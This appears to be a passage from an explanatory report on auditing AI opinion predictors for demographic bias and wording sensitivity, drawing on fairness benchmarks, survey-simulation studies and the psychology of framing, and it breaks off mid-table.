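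Borah and colleagues then swapped the labels, for example from rural to urban, and counted how often the prediction flipped. One test used only claims for which real members of both groups had given each answer in the same proportions. The label doesn't help predict the answer there, so a high flip rate suggests the model is using a shortcut. The Llama and DeepSeek models flipped far more often than the Mistral and Qwen models, especially when the label concerned education or living area.

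For claims without this matching, Borah and colleagues warn that flips don't by themselves show stereotyping, because the groups may really differ. They add that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee fairness either, since a model can pick up demographic effects indirectly. For example, if one of their prompts lists the typical beliefs of rural Americans, changing "rural" to "urban" may not change the prediction, even though the model is still treating the person as a typical rural American. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models, flips on the matched claims fell to nearly 0%. This drop is good evidence that the models had stopped reacting to the label, but much weaker evidence that they had stopped relying on the group.

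### Deciding how to treat someone

A model may also help decide what happens to a person, such as whether they get a loan or what advice they receive. Fairness researchers often test such models by changing the person's group and counting any difference in output as bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this test is too simple because treating groups differently is sometimes right. A US employer, for example, may have to accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap.

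They sort fairness tests into three kinds:

- **Descriptive tests** ask about facts, such as which groups an occupation over-represents.
- **Normative tests** ask for a judgement that rests on a value, such as who should get a job.
- **Correlation tests** measure associations without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. An example is comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

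Predicting what share of older Americans would approve of a rule is a descriptive task, even if the rule is about values, because the right answer depends on what those people actually think. Deciding whether older Americans should get a different rule is a normative task. An auditor who confuses the two may demand the same prediction for every age group because equal treatment seems fair.

Existing tests encourage this confusion. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and reported that 32 of them reward a model for ignoring group differences, although their table lists 32 components from 30 distinct benchmarks. Only three of the 37 fully specified the task and required the model to tell groups apart.

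They built eight benchmarks of their own, with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each.

| Kind | Benchmark | What the model must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Religion | Which of two countries has a higher share of a given religion |
| Descriptive | Occupation | Which group is over-represented in a US occupation |
| Descriptive | Law | When US law allows or requires different treatment |
| Descriptive | Asylum | Which religious group could more reasonably claim persecution in a country |
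| Normative | Assumptions | Which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful |
| Normative | Phrases | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| Normative | Affirmative action | Which group, if any, employers should try harder to recruit |
| Normative | Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid, for example, wearing a war bonnet |

In each benchmark, the correct answer is one group for 1,000 questions and that the groups are the same for another 1,000. Many of the questions are rewordings of each other. The law benchmark, for instance, has only 66 underlying scenarios.

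On the questions with a real difference, let A be the number of times the model picks the correct group, B the number of times it picks the wrong group, and C the number of times it sees no difference. On the questions without one, D and E count the times it wrongly picks the first or second group. The two metrics are:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware (difference awareness) is the share of real differences that the model identifies. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) falls when the model picks a group where there is no real difference. Suppose a model gets 600 of the 1,000 difference questions right and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the equality questions. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that picked the correct group in every difference question but also picked a group in every equality question would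 score 1 on DiffAware and only 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware, but not on DiffAware.

The researchers then added four "debiasing" instructions to the prompts of three larger models, such as a request to avoid relying on stereotypes. These lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on the normative benchmarks, with the asylum benchmark as the main exception. They even made models retract correct facts, such as switching from the correct answer that an occupation over-represented women to the answer that it over-represented neither sex. Instructions that encouraged models to recognise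 differences raised DiffAware but generally lowered CtxtAware, so the content of the instructions seems to matter and not just the extra text. A company that adds "avoid stereotypes" to a preference predictor's prompt should therefore check that the predictor still reflects real differences of opinion.

These scores have two weaknesses. The normative benchmarks depend on contestable values, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who opposes affirmative action would disagree with the answer key, and a model's answers might reflect the same view. The scores also depend heavily on formatting. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave the questions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They presented the answer options in 11 ways and asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning,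 with five runs of each combination. In the median case, format accounted for 90% of the variation in a model's DiffAware score on a given benchmark. The rest was variation between runs, so the figure doesn't show that format matters more than the choice of model. But models' rankings also changed drastically between formats, so a ranking based on only one format is unreliable.

### Missing ability or a mental shortcut?

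A low DiffAware score could mean that a model doesn't recognise relevant differences, or that it recognises them but defaults to equal treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. They borrow the idea of heuristic substitution from psychology, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Here the hard question is whether a group difference matters and what follows from it, and the easy answer is to treat everyone the same.

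Their remedy has the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answer the question with that decision in the prompt. They tested this on the four normative benchmarks with ten models, including Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Luna. It produced the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The alternatives included asking the model to reconsider, defining the two principles for it, and showing it a pair of solved examples.

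They also examined the neurons of seven of the smaller models. In six of them, when the model answered normally, the neurons associated with equal treatment were more active than those associated with difference awareness in over 70% of scenarios. Switching off the difference-awareness neurons lowered DiffAware by about 17% on average, far more than switching off random ones did. This suggests the models represent the distinction internally.

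The improvement in DiffAware is less convincing than it looks, because most of the models' first-stage decisions were lopsided. Exactly half the questions called for different treatment, but Llama-3-8B chose it at least 98.9% of the time on every benchmark. A model that nearly always chooses different treatment will recognise many real differences even if it is bad at telling when they matter. GPT-5.6-Luna chose different treatment for 97% of the questions about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut has moved to the first stage instead of disappearing.

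The study also replaced the first-stage decisions with correct ones. This improved answers about affirmative action and cultural appropriation but made little difference on the other two benchmarks, where deliberately wrong decisions sometimes worked just as well. So the study provides good evidence that models have some of the ability, but not that they can use it reliably. The models also had to answer in a single token, without written reasoning, which may have encouraged shortcuts.

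An auditor shouldn't assume that an under-sensitive preference predictor lacks the relevant knowledge. It may be worth asking the model whether age matters for a rule before asking for the prediction, as long as the auditor also includes rules for which age doesn't matter.

### Accurate about groups, wrong about people

The main objection to this is that an accurate group difference can still be a bad basis for judging individuals. In the invented population, 56% of older people disapprove of the rule. A predictor that had to guess each older person's answer from the label alone would do best to guess "disapprove" every time. It would be right more often than not, but what other people their age think would cause it to misclassify the 44% who approve. Assigning each older person a 44% chance of approving would correct the group's total, but everyone in the group would still get the same prediction.

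Demographics are usually a weak guide to individuals. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used data from the European Social Survey to predict people's answers from their age, gender, education, income and left-right position. Within countries, the median correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.21, so these five facts together explained only about 4% of the variation. When language models simulated individual respondents, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.027 with those of the real people.

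Using a group label also raises a moral objection that better statistics wouldn't remove. Someone might accept that older people are more worried about privacy and still think that a 70-year-old who has explained her views deserves to be taken at her word. Wang and colleagues share some of this concern. They warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and makes group differences seem fixed and legitimate. They suggest using the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle as a guide, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. That principle could justify some forms of affirmative action, but a predictor can't use it to work out what an individual thinks.

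The objection is strong when a model predicts or treats individuals. It is much weaker against an estimate that 44% of older people would approve, since that estimate explicitly includes both people who would approve and people who would not. But the objection becomes strong again if the company uses the estimate to turn off chatbot memory for everyone over 65.

### Training a model to ignore the label

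If a group label shouldn't affect how a model treats someone, developers can try to remove that sensitivity through training. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, using pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They want the substance, tone and assumptions of the response to be about equally likely under either prompt, even if names and pronouns differ.

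Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't achieve this. In the version tested, the model writes 16 responses to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training never compares responses to one prompt with responses to the other. The reward model also tended to give higher scores to responses written for the group named in the prompt, so training taught the model to treat the groups differently.

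Their most successful method compares responses under the same prompt. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the model's responses to them, and r the reward. A simple program, τ, swaps the demographic words in a response, for example from "she" to "he". Training then tries to minimise:

L = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

In a male–female pair, the first half uses the woman's prompt to compare the average score of responses written for a woman with that of responses written for a man and then reworded for a woman. The second half makes the same comparison for the man's prompt. Each half uses only one prompt, so any general preference the reward model has for one prompt over the other cancels out. This matters because the model scored identical responses higher when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person.

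Demir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way. Other language models acting as judges rated its responses more consistent than those from the other four methods tested. A simpler method that matched the model's word probabilities was less successful. When asked about the role of a female change-management executive, a model trained with the simpler method added duties such as championing gender inclusion, which it didn't give to her male counterpart. None of the methods fully prevented bias from growing during training.

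The method suits requests where group membership is irrelevant, such as advice on saving money. Demir and colleagues sorted their 2,582 pairs by whether the response should depend on the group. It should stay the same in 1,737 pairs and depend on the group in 379 (as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers), while either approach is acceptable in 466. In a second experiment, they trained on a mixture and applied the new objective only to the pairs where the response should stay the same. The judges found that responses to group-dependent requests kept their quality. But the model got fewer of Wang and colleagues' questions that require different treatment right than a model trained in the ordinary way, so it may have learned to ignore the group in some cases where it should matter.

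Predicting a group's approval is a group-dependent task. If training forced a predictor to give the same answer for both age groups in the invented population, its best compromise would be 53%, the midpoint of 62% and 44%. That is 9 points too low for the young and 9 too high for the old. The predictor would still pass every label-swap test for invariance, and its overall average would be exactly right if the groups were equally large. Demir and colleagues didn't test opinion prediction, so this follows from the aim of invariance, not from their results.

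They apply no special objective to group-dependent pairs because two good responses can differ in many valid ways, so there is no single target to train towards. Opinion prediction is easier because, if a survey has asked both groups about the rule, the gap between their answers is the target.

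## How large should a predicted group difference be?

An auditor who has decided that a group label should change the prediction still needs to know by how much. A natural starting point is the gap between the same groups in the population, such as the 18 points between young and old in the earlier invented example. The right gap also depends on what else is in the prompt, because people who differ in age tend to differ in education, income and much else.

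### Raw and conditional gaps

A raw gap compares everyone in one group with everyone in another. A conditional gap compares people who belong to different groups but share other attributes. Let Y be a person's approval, G their group (1 or 0), Z their other attributes and z one particular combination of those attributes:

Raw gap = E[Y | G = 1] − E[Y | G = 0]

Conditional gap at z = E[Y | G = 1, Z = z] − E[Y | G = 0, Z = z]

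Here E means the average among people who fit the description after the vertical bar. The invented numbers below show how much the two gaps can differ.

| | Managers | Non-managers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree | 80% | 40% | – |
| Approval among those with a degree | 70% | 65% | 5 |
| Approval among those without | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| Approval in the whole group | 66% | 53% | 13 |

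The approval rate is 13 percentage points higher among managers than non-managers overall, but only 5 points higher when both have the same education. The other 8 points arise because managers are more likely to have degrees, and people with degrees approve more often.

If the prompt contains only the job role, changing "non-manager" to "manager" should raise predicted approval by 13 points. If the prompt also states the person's education, the same change should raise it by only 5 points. A predictor that adds 13 points in both cases is counting education twice. Controlling for another attribute can also widen a gap or reverse its sign.

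The benchmark for a predicted group difference should hold fixed the attributes in the prompt and no others. With one or two attributes, an auditor can compare averages within each combination. Ten attributes produce far too many combinations for that, so the auditor needs a regression. Neither method shows how a promotion would change someone's opinions. Managers may approve more because of the job, or people who approve more may be more likely to become managers, and the predictor should reproduce the difference in either case.

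The two gaps must also be consistent with each other. In the table, the managers' 66% is the average of 70% and 50%, weighted by the share of managers with degrees. An auditor who knows the make-up of each group, say from a census, can run the predictor on full profiles, average the results for each group, and compare that average with the prediction from the label alone. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, and this check doesn't require an opinion survey.

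### Swapping one field in a real person's profile

*Plausible but Not Valid* directly compared the effect of swapping a profile field with the gap between real groups of people. The researchers gave 263 Lithuanian employees questionnaires about job performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work, which produced 12 scores per person. They then showed 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, role, education and sector, and asked the models to answer as each person would. Next, they changed one field at a time. The shifts and gaps below are averages over the 12 scores, and the last three columns are in standard deviations of the real employees' scores.

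| Field changed | Average d_z | Average shift | Range across models | Gap among real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 1.07 | 0.49 | 0.18–0.98 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.14–0.64 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01–0.15 | None detected |

The average predicted shift for role is very close to the human gap, and predictions shifted in the right direction for 99.6% of the model-score pairs. But an organisation uses one predictor, not the average of 37. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 came close to the human gap, with shifts of 0.50 and 0.47. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's shift was 0.98, about twice the human gap. On the score for helpful behaviour beyond a person's core tasks, its shift was 1.38, compared with a human gap of 0.64.

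The d_z column divides the average shift by how much the shifts vary between respondents, so it mostly measures how uniformly a model reacts. GPT-5.5 moved its answers less than DeepSeek V4 Pro did after the role swap (0.50 against 0.77), yet its d_z was more than twice as large (1.78 against 0.81) because it moved everyone by similar amounts. An auditor who compared the d_z of 1.07 with the human gap of 0.46 would therefore wrongly conclude that the models more than double the difference between managers and non-managers.

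The shift uses the human scale, but it still isn't fully comparable with the human gaps in the table, because those gaps are raw and the swaps held every other field fixed. Suppose Lithuanian managers also tend to be older, and older employees tend to score higher. Then part of the 0.46 comes from age, and a shift of 0.49 in a profile that already states the age is too large. So the shift may be somewhat exaggerated even though it closely matches the human gap. The researchers regressed each questionnaire item on the same profile fields that the models received for a different analysis, so a comparison that controls for those fields should be feasible.

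### How precise is the human gap?

The role gap is fairly well supported, since it was significant for seven of the 12 scores after correction for multiple tests. The education gap is not well supported, because only 15 of the employees had stopped at secondary education and none of the 12 differences was significant.

Averaging absolute gaps inflates the result when samples are small, because random errors in opposite directions no longer cancel out. With 15 people in one group and at most 248 in the other, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.2 standard deviations even if education made no difference. The true education gap could therefore be well below 0.44, in which case the models' shift of 0.33 might be too large instead of too small.

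The typical comparison between groups in this sample could reliably detect only gaps of 0.45 or more, and 81% of the comparisons were too weak to detect gaps below 0.3. The paper correctly notes that the human data don't support the models' shift of 0.06 for gender, but the sample was too small to reliably detect a gap of that size. Doing so would take over 4,000 people of each gender. So although the result is good evidence that the models react only slightly to gender, it is weak evidence that they shouldn't react at all.

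The invented chatbot rule, where the older label lowered predicted approval by 17 points, raises the same issue. Suppose a survey of 500 younger and 500 older people finds a gap of 12 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18, which includes 17. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to between 10 and 14, and 17 falls outside it. A magnitude relation should therefore come with a margin based on the survey's size. Auditors without a survey sometimes rely on their own expectations, for example about gender gaps, and those have no margin.

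### When group membership explains too much

An auditor can also ask how much a person's group reveals about their answer. The usual measure is η² (eta-squared), the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

It is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if everybody in a group gives the same answer but the groups differ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculate it for a model's answers and for real people's, and call the difference the stereotyping index:

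Δη² = η²(model) − η²(people)

A positive index indicates over-determination, which means treating group membership as more predictive of opinion than it is among real people.

They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B the demographic profiles of real respondents to two surveys, the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The median index was positive for every model on both surveys, whether the model had to choose one answer or give a probability for each. The most extreme case was confidence in banks, where Americans' political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Among real people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Politics does matter for attitudes to gender roles, but it explained about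 10% of the variation among people and 60% to 69% in the models.

The predicted gaps were also too large. For each question and attribute, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of each group gave answers at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. With single answers from Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the US survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Across all models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the human gap. These comparisons use raw gaps for both models and humans, because each profile combined politics with the age, race and education of a real person.

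A company might use such predictions to find the group that most strongly supports a rule. Sonnet 4.6 would have identified the wrong group in 50% of cases on the US survey and 72% on the World Values Survey. In 28% of cases on the World Values Survey, it also predicted a gap of at least 25 points between groups that really differed by 10 at most. That figure reached 41% for Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B. One question asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for making sure that everyone is provided for. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while the simulated people differed by 74.

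Some of this excess may be sampling noise. The human figures come from the full surveys, but the model figures use only about 100 profiles per question, and chance tends to inflate both η² and the gap between the highest and lowest groups in small samples. If 100 people in seven groups gave answers unrelated to their group, η² would still average about 6%. That is comparable to the median index on the US survey, which ranged from about 3 to 10 percentage points. Chance can't explain 67% of the variation or a gap of 74 points, so the extreme cases are convincing, but the size of the typical exaggeration is less certain.

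More capable models didn't do better. Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median index than Haiku 4.5 on both surveys. But all four models are older than the strongest models available in December 2026, so this is weak evidence about whether the newest models have the same problem.

### Three faults that can coexist

The stereotyping index can't distinguish gaps that are too large from groups that are too uniform, because η² rises in both cases. The invented predictors below estimate approval of a rule on a scale from 0 to 10 for two groups of equal size.

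| | Average, young | Average, old | Standard deviation within each group | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Exaggerated gap | 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Erased gap | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0% |
| Too little variety | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Nearly erased gap and too little variety | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 4% |

The predictor with too little variety has the highest η², although its gap is exactly right. The last predictor has a stereotyping index of zero, yet it shrinks the gap to a fifth of its real size and predicts that almost everybody in a group will agree. An auditor should therefore report the gap and the variation within groups separately. Which matters more depends on how the predictions are used. A company can tolerate too little variety if it only wants to know average approval, but not if it wants to know how many people would strongly object to a rule.

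This distinction may partly explain why the two studies differ. In the Lithuanian data, the models' average gaps were about the right size, but the median model's answers to individual questions varied only about half as much as real people's (0.55 times as much for job performance and 0.47 for engagement). With so little variation, group membership can look too predictive even when the gap is not exaggerated. The subject matter may also contribute, since models may have stronger stereotypes about liberals and conservatives than about Lithuanian managers.

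Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured these faults separately. They took 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini using 31 attributes. These were the person's country, nine facts about their life and 21 answers about their personal values. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change. The main measure is absolute explained variance:

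AEV = R² × Var(model's answers) / Var(real people's answers)

R² is the share of variation in the answers that a regression can predict from the 31 attributes. Multiplying by the ratio of variances puts every result on the human scale, so a model can't get a high AEV just by giving answers that vary too little.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the profile (AEV) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
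| Remaining variation | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Both models greatly exaggerated how much people with different profiles disagree and left out most of the disagreement among people with similar profiles. Repeating the same prompts doesn't fix this, since GPT-5-mini's answers varied between runs by only 12% of the remaining variation among real people.

Suchecki and Florès also used something close to a conditional yardstick. They estimated each person's expected answer, μ, by regression on all 31 attributes, then measured how much a model's answer rose when μ rose by one unit. A slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences real people show, and a slope below 1 means that it understates them. The average slopes were fairly close to 1, at 1.15 for Gemini and 0.91 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.94 for real people's own answers, but they varied widely between questions. Gemini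 doubled the real differences in social trust, with a slope of 2.0. For interest in politics, the slopes were only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini, because Gemini answered "Quite interested" for 80% of people and GPT-5-mini for 89%, while only 33% of real respondents chose that answer.

One model can also exaggerate the effect of one attribute and understate another's. In GPT-5-mini's answers, personal values accounted for almost five times as much variation as they did among real people, but country accounted for about 40% less. Both models gave a lot of weight to whichever attribute sounded most like the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance a person placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 14% among real people, for whom country mattered most.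 An auditor who tests only age and gender labels would miss these distortions.

Dividing every predicted gap by the same number wouldn't correct these errors. Gemini's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with μ, so only about a third of their variation followed the human pattern (0.59² ≈ 0.35), while the profile as a whole explained about 70%. By this rough calculation, half of the differences that Gemini predicted between profiles were absent from the human data, rather than exaggerations of real differences.

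One of the study's experiments in effect compared raw gaps with conditional ones. For each question, the researchers deleted the three attributes that most influenced GPT-5-mini. The other 28 attributes then explained 25% more variation than before (an AEV of 0.230 instead of 0.184). They would have explained the same amount if the model had simply averaged over the missing information, so GPT-5-mini must have relied more on the remaining attributes. Removing information about people therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's predictions about their group more cautious.

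### Whole surveys and digital twins

In September 2026, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published a test of whether AI survey-takers known as digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they did a poor job and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, so exaggerated gaps and too little variety appeared together here too. More reasoning doesn't seem to help much. According to Suchecki and Florès, Pew found similar rates of matching answers at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

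Errors for particular groups matter because people often use simulated surveys specifically to make predictions about groups. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and also found weaknesses in subgroup analysis, as well as large differences between models.

Adding much more information about each person helps less than we might expect. An earlier study built twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions and reported 72% accuracy on held-out answers, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested twins on new studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between twins' answers and those of the people they represent. These results are compatible because a twin can often be right by giving the most common answer,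 but a high correlation requires predicting which people will answer differently.

The five distortions in that paper's title are stereotyping, insufficient individuation, representation bias (better predictions for some kinds of people than for others), ideological bias and hyper-rationality. The last three can also make the predicted gap between groups wrong. For example, if twins answer more knowledgeably than the people they represent, they may erase a real difference between people with more and less education.

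A survey good enough to check a predictor against may also be good enough to replace it. Chen and colleagues used half of their respondents to build a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. They then compared the table with models at predicting the other half's answers. On the US survey, the best model only tied with the table, at about 59% accuracy. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table. A predictor is useful mainly for questions that people haven't been surveyed on, where there is no measured group difference to compare its prediction with. An auditor then has to test it on similar questions that people have answered, and judge whether those questions are similar enough.

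## When does a paraphrase change the question?

In the invented example, an auditor reworded the rule "A chatbot may remember personal details by default" as "A chatbot may store personal details unless the user objects", and predicted approval fell from 58% to 50%. Calling the drop an error assumes the two sentences mean the same thing. "Same meaning" has at least three senses, and a paraphrase can preserve one but not the others.

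Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true while the other is false, as with "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die". They are information equivalent if a listener learns nothing relevant from hearing one instead of the other, not even about why the speaker chose it. Two rules are the same proposal if adopting either would permit, require and forbid the same conduct by the same people or organisations.

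The last sense matters most here, because people approve or reject a rule instead of judging it true or false. Someone could agree that "Chatbots remember personal details by default" is accurate and still oppose the practice. Two rules can also propose the same thing but convey different information. "A chatbot may continue to remember personal details by default" grants the same permission as the original rule, but it also implies that chatbots already do this.

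### Equivalent descriptions and equal preferences

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that such differences in wording shouldn't matter. Their principle, called description invariance, is that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same preferences. If d₁ and d₂ describe the same option, and V is the value a person places on an option as described, then:

V(d₁) = V(d₂)

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, quote a 1986 passage in which Tversky and Kahneman call the principle "so basic that it is tacitly assumed". The reasoning behind it is that if the outcome is the same, nothing a person should care about has changed.

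People often violate the principle. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. In the other, they choose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies. The options are the same, but people choose the certain one more often when the problem describes lives saved. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) showed both versions to the same participants. Among those who passed a comprehension check, 71% chose the certain option in the lives-saved version and 55% in the deaths version.

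Even in this textbook case, researchers disagree about whether the descriptions are equivalent. Some argue that people understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". In a 1995 experiment by Kühberger, the effect disappeared when the description added that 400 people would not be saved. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this reading explains framing effects in general, because similar effects occur in gambles for money, where it is unlikely. *On glasses half full or half empty* argues that researchers must settle how people reasonably interpret the options before asking whether their choices are rational. An auditor should likewise work out what each wording proposes before counting a difference in the predictor's responses as an error.

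### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that it can be rational to respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions. A speaker's choice between them may reveal what the speaker knows or thinks.

Let "A" and "B" be two equivalent wordings, and let C be some background fact that matters to the listener. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true, then by Bayes' rule hearing "A" is better evidence for C than hearing "B":

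If P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

For example, "A chatbot isn't required to forget personal details by default" grants the same permission as the original rule, since whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. But a company is more likely to write it if people have been demanding that chatbots be required to forget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies choose this wording 60% of the time when there are such demands and 10% of the time otherwise, and write "may remember" in all other cases. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of such demands should raise that to 86% after reading "isn't required to forget" and lower it to 31% after reading "may remember". Learning that many people object to a practice can be a good reason to examine it more critically.

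Sher and McKenzie found that speakers do choose words in this way. In one experiment, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if only one side of the die was black, but only 36% did so if five sides were. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected. In another experiment, participants more often described a research team by its success rate when the team was impressive than when it was incompetent, although both teams had the same record. Listeners pick up on such patterns too. Participants were more likely to hand over a cup that had started out full when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup". In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly treat framing effects as a sensible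 response to messages that convey different information.

This argument justifies the direction of an effect, but not its size. A listener may be right to think slightly less of a treatment described by its death rate, but wrong to reject it. The argument is also weaker for choices involving risk. Sher and McKenzie found that 81% of participants who preferred the certain option in the disease problem described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most participants described the gamble as a mixture of lives saved and deaths, whereas the standard problem describes both options in the same terms. McKenzie and colleagues still consider leakage unproven in such cases, because nobody has shown why describing both options as gains would be a reason to prefer the certain one.

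If software wrote the paraphrase for an audit, nobody chose the wording because of some background fact, so it contains no real clue about the rule. Survey respondents don't know this and may still infer something about the rule from the wording. Whether the prediction should change therefore depends on what it is meant to estimate. A company that plans to publish the new wording may want to forecast the public's reaction, including these inferences, while one that wants to know whether people support the rule itself should want the prediction to stay the same.

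### Can people rationally prefer one description of the same thing?

The leakage argument requires the listener to learn something. Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, goes further and argues that people can rationally value the same outcome differently under two descriptions even when they know that it is the same outcome. He calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. If F₁(o) and F₂(o) are two ways of framing outcome o, and X is an alternative, they have this form:

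F₁(o) is preferred to X, and X is preferred to F₂(o)

Bermúdez's main example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to obtain a wind for the Greek fleet. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his people, and prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following the goddess's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez argues that each frame draws attention to a different value. He thinks a complex response is appropriate when a situation involves several values that can't be reduced to one. Someone might similarly approve of "a chatbot that remembers what matters to you" and reject "a chatbot that keeps a file on you", knowing that both describe the same product.

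The article attracted many published replies. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022) argues that such preferences hold only if all else is equal. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess than fail his people, but all else isn't equal when obeying means killing his daughter. The reply adds that if frames are among the things people choose between, people can rationally respond to them and still accept the principle that equivalent descriptions deserve equal treatment. *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* (Weisel and Zultan, 2022) argues that Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of those outcomes.

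These objections are particularly strong when a company asks people to approve a rule, because it wants their overall judgement and not their reaction to one aspect. But some people may not have a settled overall judgement, because preferences may be incomplete, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. Suppose someone cares two to three times as much about privacy as about convenience, but has never decided on an exact figure. One rule scores 5 for both, and another scores 4 for privacy and 7.5 for convenience. The first is better if privacy counts three times as much, and the second is better if it counts twice as much. If this person chooses the first rule under one wording and the second under another, neither choice is clearly a mistake.

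When a person's preferences are incomplete, no single rating is the true one, so it's harder to say what a predictor should return. But incompleteness doesn't explain why a particular wording would push many undecided people in the same direction. Bermúdez's argument doesn't excuse sensitivity to every edit either, since some edits, such as moving "by default" to the start of a sentence, don't draw attention to a new value.

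### Edits that turn one rule into another

Many rewordings raise a simpler problem, which is that they change the proposal. Six kinds of edit are worth checking for.

| Edit | Original | Reworded | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Citizens may comment" | "Everyone may comment" | Who or what the rule covers |
| Strength | "Companies should encrypt records" | "It is necessary for companies to encrypt records" | How binding the rule is |
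| Modality | "A chatbot may refuse" | "A chatbot is able to refuse" | A permission becomes a claim about ability |
| Negation | "A chatbot need not refuse" | "A chatbot must not refuse" | The absence of a duty becomes a ban |
| Presupposition | "Companies shouldn't sell data" | "Companies should stop selling data" | The rule now implies that they sell data already |
| Duty bearer | "Companies must delete old records" | "Users must delete old records" | Who has to act |

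A changed presupposition may alter only the information that comes with the proposal. The other five changes usually alter the proposal itself. The table below applies this check to five rewordings of "A chatbot may remember personal details by default".

| Rewording | Edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "By default, a chatbot may remember personal details" | Word order only | Same proposal, so the prediction should stay put |
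| "A chatbot isn't required to forget personal details by default" | Negation | Same proposal, but different information |
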